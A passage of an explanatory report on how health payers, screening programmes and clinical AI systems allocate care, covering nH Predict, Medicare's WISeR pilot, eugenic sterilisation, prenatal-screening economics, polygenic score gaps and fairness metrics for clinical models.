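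An accurate assessment could still produce too small a budget if the government set the amounts to meet a spending target. The government has good reason to control spending, since the department's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026) describes costs that are growing much faster than those of comparable programmes and could threaten the scheme's future. Some support budgets have been falling since October under the NDIS's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026), separately from the new method. Until the government publishes the calculations, outsiders cannot tell how much the new budgets will depend on need and how much on a spending target.

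### nH Predict and the length of nursing-home stays

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover people on Medicare, mostly those over 65. They usually cover a period of rehabilitation in a nursing home after a serious illness or injury. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, made a tool called nH Predict to forecast how much of this care a patient will need. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of about 6 million earlier patients in a database.

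A forecast of the average stay may be useful for planning when someone will go home. But if the insurer treats it as a limit, patients as a group get less care than they need, even when the average is accurate. Suppose five similar patients need 10, 12, 15, 20 and 43 days, an average of 20. If coverage ends at day 20 for everyone, the fifth patient loses 23 days. The insurer pays for 77 days instead of 100, because the patients who recover early still leave early.

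The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the tool in this way. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin) reported that the insurer stopped paying in July 2022, after ruling that he could safely leave the nursing home. Lokken lost several appeals, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. The other patient, Dale Tetzloff, had a stroke, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. The insurer stopped paying after 20 days, resumed when his wife won an appeal, and stopped again after 40.

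UnitedHealth denies the claims. It told Payerchin that it does not use the tool to decide coverage, and that the forecast only helps staff, families and care providers plan what a patient may need. It said its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan.

The complaint's most quoted figure is a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials. Some of the patients who didn't appeal may have gone without care they needed, but the appeals don't show how many.

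Internal documents are better evidence of how the company used the forecasts. According to Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, they show that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. This is hard to reconcile with the description of the tool as only a guide, but it does not prove that the forecast decided any particular denial.

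A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was expanding its use of automation during this period, but the figures do not separate the effect of nH Predict from that of other changes.

In February 2025 the federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the lawsuit's seven claims, largely because Medicare law overrides them. The judge let the families pursue their claims that the company broke its contract and its duty of good faith. The case was still going in late September 2026, when Potter wrote that it had forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information. The courts have not decided whether the tool caused wrongful denials. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

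### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization, in which the payer must approve a treatment before covering it. A pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began requiring it on 1 January 2026 for more than a dozen services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot should run until the end of 2031. Traditional Medicare covers about 6.4 million people in those states, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

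Six technology companies, one in each state, review the requests. They use AI to check whether a treatment is clinically appropriate and meets Medicare's coverage rules. A human clinician must review every denial, so the software cannot refuse a request on its own.

The government's case rests partly on the fact that traditional Medicare pays doctors and suppliers more when they provide more services. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* before criticising the pilot. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, cited an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending. It chose services it considers prone to fraud or of little value to patients, including steroid injections into the spine, skin substitutes for wounds, and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. A randomised trial published in 2002 found that the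 knee surgery worked no better than a sham operation. Refusing it can save money and spare a patient an unnecessary procedure.

Payers can also reduce waste without prior authorization. On the day WISeR began, CMS cut what it pays for skin substitutes to $127.14 per square centimetre. Think Global Health reports that this should reduce spending on them by 90% and save nearly $20 billion a year.

### How the WISeR companies are paid

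The AI companies receive a percentage of the Medicare savings. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* quotes a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor scores on quality measures also reduce its pay.

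The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a procedure costs $4,000, the company's share is 10%, and there is a probability p that an appeal will reverse a wrongful denial. The company's expected payment for wrongly denying the request is:

10% × $4,000 × (1 − p) = $400 × (1 − p)

The reviewer earns nothing from this request by approving it. If one wrongful denial in ten is reversed on appeal and the payment taken back, the expected payment for a wrongful denial is still $360. Taking back payments therefore removes the incentive only if every wrongly refused patient appeals and wins. The quality penalties could offset more of the incentive, depending on their size and whether the measures detect wrongful denials.

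This incentive comes from the payment rule, so even a perfectly accurate AI system would not remove it. The calculation of savings does not include the patient's health. A company could still review requests fairly, and the incentive alone does not show that any company acted on it.

### Delays, denials and the October records

Many of the pilot's documented problems have more ordinary causes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records in March 2026 and released about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes them as evidence of widespread delays and denials, with reports of harm to patients. On 27 October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more pages,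 including letters from January to March in which CMS challenged four of the six companies.

| Company | State | What CMS wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days; the limit was three |
| Zyter | Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters to patients or providers |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline; CMS threatened to withhold payment |
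| Virtix Health | Washington | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and patterns of denials raised questions |

The first three problems are poor administration. CMS could fix them without changing how it pays the companies, and Genzeon and Zyter both said they had largely fixed them. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the faults had not affected clinical reviews. The denials in Washington are harder to classify, because they could result from misunderstood rules, weak software or the incentive to refuse. As Hanson points out, the letters do not show whether anyone lost care they needed.

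The figures for delays are better than those for denials. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. The state's hospital association ran the survey and a Democratic senator published it, and both oppose or have criticised the programme, so it is not neutral evidence. Even so, any system that requires permission first causes some delay, even for patients whose requests are eventually approved.

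*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who gets a spinal injection for back pain every three months at a clinic two and a half hours away. In February he arrived to find he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later. When the clinic asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about his pain, he did not go. If a patient like Curry gives up on a treatment, Medicare saves the same amount whether or not the treatment would have helped.

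In May 2026, GAO concluded that WISeR effectively transfers decisions about some Medicare claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted along party lines against ending the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026.

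## How have population health programmes treated people at genetic risk?

The payers in the last section saved money on people who already needed care. A programme aimed at genetic risk can save money earlier, by reducing the number of people born with an expensive condition. In the early twentieth century, many US states tried to prevent such births by force.

### Sterilisation for the good of the state

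Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. Eugenicists, who wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, saw disabled people as economic and moral threats, according to *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah*. A Massachusetts pamphlet reprinted in *Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities* advocated confining "feeble-minded" women of childbearing age as "a good financial investment". *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913) appealed to the good of the state, but admitted that sterilisation would take away a right "as old as the human race".

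The early sterilisation laws had legal flaws, so the eugenicist Harry Laughlin drafted a model law, which Virginia followed closely in 1924. The state tested its law on Carrie Buck, a young woman in one of its institutions, claiming that she, her mother and her baby were all feeble-minded. *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America* recounts that the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation "for the protection and health of the state" in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination, but Buck gained nothing from the operation, while vaccination also protects the person who receives it.

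*Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* reports that almost 70,000 people were forcibly sterilised in the United States, and that disabled, Black, Indigenous and queer people were disproportionately affected. The federal government was still funding sterilisations without consent in the 1970s, and the Supreme Court has never overturned *Buck v. Bell*, which upheld compulsory sterilisation. Sweden allowed forced sterilisation from 1935 to 1975, while a British sterilisation bill failed in 1931 (*Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*).

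Many of the diagnoses were wrong. Historians later found that Buck had become pregnant after a rape and that her daughter did well at school. Better genetics would have corrected some of the state's predictions, but sterilisation would have harmed a correctly diagnosed woman just as much.

### Sickle-cell carriers in the 1970s

Sickle-cell disease is a painful blood disorder that shortens life. A child gets it by inheriting an altered copy of a gene from each parent. People with one altered copy are called carriers and are usually healthy, but each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of having the disease. About one in 13 Black Americans is a carrier.

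In the early 1970s, about a dozen US states made sickle-cell testing compulsory for some people, usually Black schoolchildren or couples who wanted to marry. Doctors then had no treatment that greatly changed the course of the disease and no routine prenatal test, so a carrier could do little with the result except avoid having children with another carrier. Some of the laws confused carriers with people who had the disease.

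*Societal implications of expanded universal carrier screening* reports that this screening increased stigma and discrimination against carriers. Some airlines refused to hire carriers or grounded those they employed, and some life insurers charged carriers more. There does not seem to be a reliable count of people who lost work or cover.

According to *Genomic medicine in the military*, the US Navy began screening recruits after four sickle cell carriers died while training at moderate altitude. In 1970, a military safety committee restricted carriers' work in aviation, diving, special forces and high-altitude parachuting. Evidence on whether carriers were at higher risk became increasingly conflicting, and in 1981 the Department of Defense ordered the services to drop the restrictions. They had applied to all carriers, even though the risk to any one carrier, if real, was small.

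Sickle-cell screening became much more useful once its purpose was to find and treat affected newborns. A trial published in 1986 found that daily penicillin cut serious infections in young children with the disease by 84%, which gave states a strong reason to test at birth. The same tests still identify carriers. *Newborn Screening for Hemoglobinopathies and Thalassemias* notes that follow-up for carriers' families varies, partly because most programmes don't aim to find carriers.

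### Counting averted births as savings

Prenatal screening is voluntary, but some economic evaluations of it still count fewer disabled people as a financial gain. Benn, Curnow and colleagues (2015), in *An Economic Analysis of Cell-Free DNA Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing*, calculated how much the US health system could pay for a newer blood test without spending more overall. The test examines fragments of DNA from the placenta in the pregnant woman's blood. It detects more cases of Down syndrome than older screening and gives fewer false alarms. The break-even price was $744 per pregnancy:

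| Source of the saving | Amount per pregnancy |
|---|---|
| Older screening tests no longer needed | $369 |
| Lifetime costs of affected births | $286 |
| Less follow-up testing and counselling | $89 |

The $286 comes almost entirely from Down syndrome. Benn and colleagues assumed that 87% of women who received a diagnosis would end the pregnancy. On that assumption, the new test would lead to 1,196 fewer births of children with Down syndrome a year than the old one. At their estimated lifetime cost of $677,000 per affected child, that comes to about $810 million, or $283 for each of roughly 2.86 million screened pregnancies. Three other chromosome conditions account for the remaining $3.

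If no woman ended a pregnancy, the break-even price would fall to $459, so each decision to continue a pregnancy makes the test look like worse value. The calculation counts no benefit from the life of the person born. Benn and colleagues wrote that they did not intend to place a monetary value on an affected child's life, and parts of their case do not depend on averted births. For example, the new test would reduce invasive procedures, which carry a small risk of miscarriage, from 61,430 to 24,596 a year. Some of the authors worked for Illumina and Natera, which sell such tests.

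In *Cost-effectiveness of different screening strategies for Down syndrome*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used records from more than 140,000 women in the Chinese city of Changsha. Offering everyone the newer test cost an extra 1.19 million yuan for each additional case found, compared with the strategy with the lowest cost per case. They judged this worthwhile because it was less than the "socioeconomic burden" of a person with Down syndrome. Their costings assumed that every pregnancy diagnosed with the condition would be terminated. Some of them work for companies that make the tests.

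*Benefits and harms adopted by health economic assessments* (Png, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 242 evaluations of screening in pregnancy and found that only 28% included the long-term costs of the condition screened for. The share that counted averted births as savings must be smaller, because many of the evaluations concerned treatable infections. Png and colleagues point out that a fall in births may look like a saving to society but a devastating harm to families who value life with a disabled child.

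Using QALYs instead of money would not solve the problem. As *Systematic review of economic evaluations in thalassaemia screening programmes globally* explains, an analyst would have to compare the QALYs of a person who has an inherited blood disorder with those of someone who is never born. Many evaluations avoid this comparison by reporting only a cost per case found.

### The disability-rights objection and the reply

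In the early days of Down syndrome screening, the epidemiologists Zena Stein and Mervyn Susser argued for screening all pregnant women to achieve the "almost total prevention" of the condition. Dondorp, de Wert and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy and prevention*, describe two objections to this aim. Women might come under pressure to end pregnancies, and people with the condition would have reason to ask how welcome they were in society.

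The second concern is related to the expressivist objection that testing to select against disability expresses a judgement that disabled people's lives are worth less. Magnusson (2025), in *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, argues that critics must also explain how expressing this judgement wrongs anyone. He thinks theories of equality based on how people relate to each other can explain this, but only within limits. The objection is easier to make against the economic evaluations than against the test, because the evaluations record a person with Down syndrome only as a cost.

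The usual reply is that screening exists to give women an informed choice. Dondorp and colleagues defend this aim for serious conditions. They argue that a programme should be judged by whether women can decide for themselves, not by how many pregnancies end. Some women use the information to prepare. In *Uptake, outcomes, and costs of implementing non-invasive prenatal testing for Down's syndrome*, a study of eight UK maternity units, 13 of the 42 women diagnosed after the non-invasive test continued the pregnancy, compared with 2 of the 29 who went straight to an invasive test. The numbers are small, and women who already expected to continue may have preferred the non-invasive test because it is safer.

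The reply works for a programme that really judges its success by the choice it gives people, but it does not justify approving a test because of the births it would prevent. A payer that accepted the reply would leave the $286 out of Benn and colleagues' calculation and pay up to about $458.

The harm to disabled people is harder to document here than in the sterilisation or sickle-cell programmes. Some writers expect that fewer affected births would weaken the incentive to develop treatments or society's willingness to support families. *Societal implications of expanded universal carrier screening* found no empirical studies showing that offering carrier tests to everyone had caused stigma or discrimination.

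### Why polygenic scores work less well for some groups

Sickle-cell disease and Down syndrome each have a single genetic cause. Most common diseases involve thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, which researchers combine in a polygenic score:

score = Σ (estimated effect of a variant × number of copies the person carries)

Each person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given genetic variant. Researchers estimate the effects of these variants in genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease. In mid-2025, people of European ancestry made up 90.53% of participants in these studies, according to *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026).

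The variants in a score are often only markers that people tend to inherit along with the variant that affects the disease. These patterns of inheritance differ between populations, so a good marker in Europeans can be a poor one in people of African ancestry. Variants that are rare in Europeans may also be missing from the score. Differences in environment and access to healthcare can further reduce the score's accuracy.

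*Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* cites an analysis of 17 traits in which polygenic scores trained on people of European ancestry lost about 37% of their accuracy in people of South Asian ancestry, 50% in those of East Asian ancestry and 78% in those of African ancestry. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (Oselu, Isewon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of about 80% for African ancestry across 245 traits. Accuracy here means the share of the variation between people that a score explains, so a score that explained 10% of the variation in Europeans would explain only about 2% in people of African ancestry.

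Adjusting genetic scores so that every group has the same average can remove real differences. In *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a standard adjustment to a score for skin colour, and it removed all the differences between groups, although these are real and strongly genetic. The same adjustment could hide a group's higher risk of disease. But unadjusted scores could show a difference that does not exist, because differences in average scores can come from the way researchers collected the data.

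### When screening goes to the highest scores

Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each have a 5% average risk of a cancer, so each group will have 500 cases. A polygenic score can pick out a tenth of group 1 with a 12% risk. It works less well in group 2, where the highest-scoring tenth has a 7% risk. A programme has 1,000 scans, and each scan finds the cancer if it is there.

| Who gets the scans | Cases found in group 1 | Cases found in group 2 | Total |
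|---|---|---|---|
| People chosen at random | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| People with the highest predicted risk | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Half from each group's top tenth | 60 | 35 | 95 |

Using the score to find the most cases more than doubles the number found, but group 2 does worse than under random selection. Better training data would help group 2 and raise the total. Until researchers have those data, sharing the scans equally would mean finding 25 fewer cases. Even in group 1, 380 of the 500 cases occur outside the top tenth.

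A programme might know that one group has a higher average risk but lack a genetic score suited to that group. BARCODE1, a UK trial of prostate cancer screening, calculated polygenic scores for 6,393 men and offered scans and biopsies to those in the top tenth. Of the 468 who had them, 187 had cancer (*From inherited susceptibility to tumor state*). All the men were of European ancestry because the score available at the time was not suitable for others. Yet Black men in the UK have a one in four lifetime risk of prostate cancer, compared with one in eight for men of European ancestry (*Assessment of a Polygenic Risk Score in Screening for Prostate Cancer*). A newer score covers more ancestries, but it still separates high-risk from average-risk men less well among those of African ancestry than among other men.

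*An apparent quandary* argues that it would be unfair to withhold scores until they work equally well for everyone, since every group can gain something from them. This is convincing when a score adds to what patients already get, but less so when the number of scans is fixed, because better predictions for one group can then leave another with fewer scans. Few health services yet use polygenic scores to ration screening, so the harm in the second row of my example is still a forecast for most real programmes.

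Cancer screening based on polygenic risk scores can also disadvantage people with high scores. *Projected clinical utility of polygenic risk score-stratified cancer screening* found that such programmes spare low-risk people unnecessary tests but expose high-risk people to more false alarms and more treatment of cancers that would never have hurt them.

### Genetic risk and insurance

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) prohibits health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. *Re-Examining Genetic Screening and Oral Contraceptives* points out that it does not cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance. In most states, a life insurer can therefore charge a healthy woman more, or refuse her, because she has inherited a high risk of breast cancer. Florida banned this in 2020.

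Insurers argue that people who know they are at high risk will buy more cover, which raises premiums for everyone else. However, the same review reports that people who have an inherited tendency to form blood clots but no symptoms have had difficulty getting life or disability insurance or have paid more for it. Fear of discrimination is probably more widespread than discrimination, but the fear can still do harm if it leads someone to refuse a useful test.

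Other countries restrict insurers more. Canada made it an offence in 2017 to require a genetic test, or the results of one, as a condition of a contract. In the UK, an agreement between the government and insurers lets companies ask for predictive test results only for Huntington's disease, and only for life cover above £500,000. Australia relied on the industry's own limits until 2024, when its government promised a legal ban.

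These rules matter more as health services begin to sequence newborns' genomes, because a child can't consent to a record that may last a lifetime. England's Generation Study, which aims to sequence 100,000 babies, requires a parent's consent and looks only for treatable conditions that usually appear in early childhood. It does not report adult cancer risks, and researchers plan to ask the children at 16 whether they want to stay in the study. Png and colleagues warn that newborn sequencing could lead to unnecessary diagnoses and treatment if nobody assesses it properly. Only 5 of the 337 evaluations of pregnancy and newborn screening in their review counted overdiagnosis. The children in the Generation Study are still too young for anyone to know whether their data will be used against them.

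### Treatments for very few patients

Finding a genetic disease early helps a child most when there is a treatment. About 7,000 rare diseases affect more than 400 million people, but only around 5% of the diseases have an approved treatment, according to *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs* (Pan, Skroumpelos and colleagues, 2026).

Rare diseases cause two problems for a payer that wants the most health for its money. Trials have few patients, so a drug's benefit is uncertain, and prices tend to be high because the company has fewer patients from whom to recover its costs. Recovering £500 million in development costs would take £50,000 per patient with 10,000 patients, but £2.5 million per patient with 200. A rare-disease drug could therefore fail a standard cost-effectiveness test even if it helped each patient as much as a drug for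 a common disease. Expensive care can add to the problem, as it did in the Duchenne calculations.

Several countries have special routes or rules. NICE assesses some drugs for very rare diseases as "highly specialised technologies". These have the higher cost limits mentioned in the first section, and the top limit applies only to drugs that give each patient at least 30 extra QALYs. Pan and colleagues also found modified methods at agencies in Scotland, Wales, the Netherlands and Canada, but they consider these changes inconsistent and say they often leave the underlying problem unsolved. Pan and colleagues work for the drug company MSD (Merck in the United States) and for a consultancy. Their proposals would generally make it easier to justify high prices, at the expense of other patients' care.

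High prices could also affect decisions about screening. *Genomics and justice* warns that health services might invest in carrier and prenatal testing to limit births with an "expensive" disorder, as happened with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, in low-income countries. This is still mainly a fear in wealthy countries, but an expensive drug would strengthen the financial case for preventing births even if it greatly improved children's lives. For example, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy went on sale in the United States in 2019 for about $2.1 million, and an evaluation like Benn and colleagues' would count that price among the savings from each averted birth.

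## How does a clinical AI trained on average results come to serve some patients worse?

Polygenic scores work less well for people of African ancestry partly because so few of them are in the data. The same can happen to any small group of patients when developers train a clinical AI, because training normally minimises the average error over everyone in the records. Hospitals and developers then use other population-wide totals when they set an alert threshold, share out beds, define a reward or average people's ratings.

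### Training on the average

Developers begin with a loss function, a rule that turns each wrong prediction into a penalty. They then search for the model settings, written θ, that make the average penalty as small as possible:

choose θ to minimise (1/n) × Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of patients in the training data, xᵢ is the data in patient i's record, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction, yᵢ is the actual outcome, and L is the loss. Each patient has the same weight, so a group's influence depends on its size.

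Suppose the data cover 950 patients with the usual symptoms of an illness and 50 with a rare disability that changes those symptoms. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Developers are choosing between two models.

| Model | Errors among the 950 | Errors among the 50 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% (95 patients) | 40% (20 patients) | 11.5% |
| Second | 12% (114 patients) | 15% (7.5 patients) | 12.15% |

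Training would select the first model, because the second would prevent 12.5 errors among the disabled patients but cause 19 more among everyone else. The second model would lower each disabled patient's chance of an error by 25 percentage points and raise each other patient's by 2. If disabled patients made up more than about 7.4% of the data instead of 5%, training would select the second model, even with the same error rates in each group.

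The disabled patients do worse because of the model's errors, as patient E did in the first section. Better data or a more flexible model might lower their error rate to 15% without harming anyone else, which would remove the trade-off between groups. Until developers find such a model, the training objective determines which patients are most affected by errors. Some training methods protect the worst-served group instead, but they usually make the average result somewhat worse.

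Averages can also hide the problem from a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. The first model is right 88.5% of the time, which sounds acceptable. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, use the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a model performs well overall but poorly in one or more subgroups.

### Alert thresholds and scarce beds

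A hospital that uses a risk model to warn staff has to choose the level of risk that sets off an alert. If a false alarm does an amount of harm F and a missed case does an amount M, the total expected harm is lowest when the threshold is:

F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the alert threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. A patient with a true risk of 16% should trigger an alert. If the model underestimates risk by half for people with that patient's disability, it predicts 8% and does not trigger an alert.

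A perfectly accurate model could still fail some patients, because F and M are averages. A patient who cannot speak may be unable to tell a nurse that they feel worse, so a missed alert could harm them more than it would harm most patients. If a missed alert were 19 times as harmful to this patient as a false alarm, the right threshold for them would be 5%. At a true risk of 8%, they would need an alert but would not get one under the hospital's single threshold.

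When the number of beds is fixed, whether a patient gets one also depends on everyone else's scores. In Ferzana's simulation of 500 patients competing for scans and beds, the risk-threshold rule and the benefit-based rule used the same predictions, with an AUC of 0.85. The benefit-based rule estimated benefit by multiplying the expected fall in each patient's risk by a severity weight.

Suppose one patient has a 60% risk of getting worse, which a monitored bed would reduce to 55%, and another has a 30% risk, which a bed would reduce to 10%. If their conditions are equally severe, ranking patients by risk gives the bed to the first, while ranking them by benefit gives it to the second, whose risk would fall by 20 percentage points instead of 5.

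The benefit-based rule beat the threshold rule by more as places became scarcer, and it produced 45–60% more total utility than assigning places at random. Ferzana did not report results by age or disability. But a patient whose long-term illness responds only slightly to treatment would tend to rank low under the benefit-based rule, even if the estimates were accurate. Ferzana acknowledges that maximising total utility may conflict with a fair distribution and suggests adding explicit fairness constraints.

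### What a reward leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a system learns which series of actions produces the most reward over time. Ferzana gives the standard objective:

choose the policy π that maximises E[Σₜ γᵗ × R(sₜ, aₜ)]

In this formula, sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is the action, R is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The best-known medical example is the "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It learned to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from intensive care records. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, and for each state the system chose among 25 combinations of doses of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. It gained 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. Mortality was lowest among patients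 whose doctors had given doses close to the ones it recommended. This does not prove its doses were better, because doctors may have given different doses to patients who were already more likely to die.

The reward depended on whether patients survived, so it did not penalise them for being old or disabled. It was also the same for a survivor who recovered fully and one who left hospital with severe brain damage. The recommended dose for each state depended on how patients in that state had done on average. Someone with a rare heart condition that makes extra fluid dangerous could have been grouped with patients who had similar measurements but needed the fluid.

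A small change to the reward can disadvantage a new group of patients. Suppose designers subtract one point for each day in intensive care, to free up beds, and continuing treatment raises a patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × 200 = 40 points. The system would continue treating a patient who needed 30 more days but stop treating one who needed 50. Patients who recover slowly would lose treatment even though it would raise their chance of survival by the same amount and the system's predictions were correct.

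### Averaged ratings and rubrics

After large language models have learned from large amounts of writing, developers tune them further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers tune the language model to get the highest average predicted rating. If 90 out of 100 raters like advice to walk for half an hour a day, and the 10 who cannot walk find it useless, the advice still rates well on average.

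Developers also use grading rubrics, which award points for different features of an answer. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for the right diagnosis, 5 for clear advice and 1 for checking that the patient can follow the advice. An otherwise perfect answer without the check gets 15 points out of 16. If the check matters in only one test conversation in 20, and is graded only there, a model that always omits it loses about 0.3% of its average score.

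In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) examined what models learn from many people's pooled choices. They used records of 132 people who had each made 40 decisions about which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They tuned four open models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other 10. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%.

In a second version of the experiment, people could toss a coin instead of picking a patient. The tuned models learned to choose the coin toss too, but more than 60% of their tosses were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. Tuning brought the models closer to people's overall pattern of choices without teaching them which decisions people found hard. The experiment did not test whether tuning made medical advice worse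 for any group of patients.

### Performance by age, and the gap in data on disability

A model can be much more accurate for one age group than another. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* tested a language model on real emergency notes about pairs of children. When an infant was the more urgent case, the model identified the right child nearly 90% of the time. When an adolescent was more urgent than an infant, it was right only about half the time. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, the average accuracy would be about 70%, which is far from the accuracy for either group.

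The model predicted deaths and longer stays in intensive care at least as well as clinicians' urgency scores did. It was less accurate at predicting which children would be admitted to hospital (85% compared with 91%). A model that looked useful overall could therefore disadvantage an adolescent.

According to *AI Triage in Primary Care*, datasets for developing triage systems often include too few older adults, which increases the risk for people with unusual symptoms or little experience of digital services. The article also warns that checking age and ethnicity only separately can miss errors affecting older people from minority ethnic groups, particularly if they also face a language barrier.

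The evidence on disability is much thinner. There does not seem to be a reliable figure for how often clinical datasets omit it, or a good comparison of triage models' accuracy for disabled and non-disabled patients. Health records mainly list diagnoses, which are a poor guide to what someone can do. Cerebral palsy, for example, affects some people who walk and talk easily and others who can do neither. If the records don't make that distinction, a model could have an error rate of 10% for one group and 40% for the other, and its developers would be unable to discover the difference.

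Even when the records are good, the problem is harder to measure in a small group of patients. If developers set aside a fifth of the data in the earlier example for testing, the test set would include about 10 disabled patients. Four errors among those 10 would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

### Why fairness measures give different answers

Developers who have data on subgroups still need to decide what to compare. Matos and colleagues found 62 fairness measures in 41 studies, and only 18 of those measures had been designed for healthcare.

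Suppose a model sorts 200 younger and 200 older patients into high and low risk of a serious illness. In both age groups, half of the high-risk patients and a tenth of the low-risk patients later become ill. In total, 80 of the older patients and 40 of the younger ones become ill.

| Question | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model rate as high risk? | 25% (50 of 200) | 75% (150 of 200) |
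| Of those who became ill, what share had the model rated as high risk? | 63% (25 of 40) | 94% (75 of 80) |
| Of those rated as high risk, what share became ill? | 50% (25 of 50) | 50% (75 of 150) |

The independence criterion requires the figures in the top row to be equal across groups. Separation requires equal figures in the middle row and also among people who stay well. Sufficiency requires a score to mean the same in each group, as it does in the bottom row. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that these criteria generally conflict when an illness is more common in one group than another.

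The model in the table meets the sufficiency criterion, so a doctor could give a younger and an older patient the same explanation of a high-risk result. Yet the model misses 15 of the 40 younger people who become ill and only 5 of the 80 older ones, so a younger person who will become ill is six times as likely to be missed. Wang and colleagues prefer separation for allocating scarce care, because people with similar needs should have a similar chance of being correctly prioritised.

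Separation works only if the recorded outcome is a good measure of need. Of the 62 measures that Matos and colleagues found, 47 compare predictions with recorded outcomes. An accurate cost model could therefore score well on many of those and still fail people who get too little care. Only one of the 62, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical usefulness. It weighs the cases a model finds in each group against the false alarms it causes.

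Wang and colleagues propose a new measure for survival models, such as those that help to rank patients for transplants. The usual measure, the concordance index, takes two patients and asks how often the one who dies sooner had the higher predicted risk. Their version also takes account of which groups the two patients belong to:

xCI(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, patient i is in group a, patient j is in group b)

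R is a patient's predicted risk and T is the time until death or another event. If a and b are the same group, the result is that group's ordinary concordance index.

Suppose two patients in group a have risk scores of 40 and 20 and die after one and three years, respectively. Two patients in group b have scores of 80 and 60 and die after two and four years. The model ranks the patients perfectly within each group. But whenever someone in group a dies before someone in group b, the person in group a has the lower score, so xCI(a, b) is 0. If a hospital has two places and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, both go to group b, although a patient in group a dies first.

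The UK's liver score had a similar fault because developers built separate survival models for people with and without cancer. Checking each model only on its own patients could have missed the fault. However, a perfect result on the new measure would not help patient C from the first section, who ranks low because treatment is accurately predicted to add only a few years.

### How language models choose between patients

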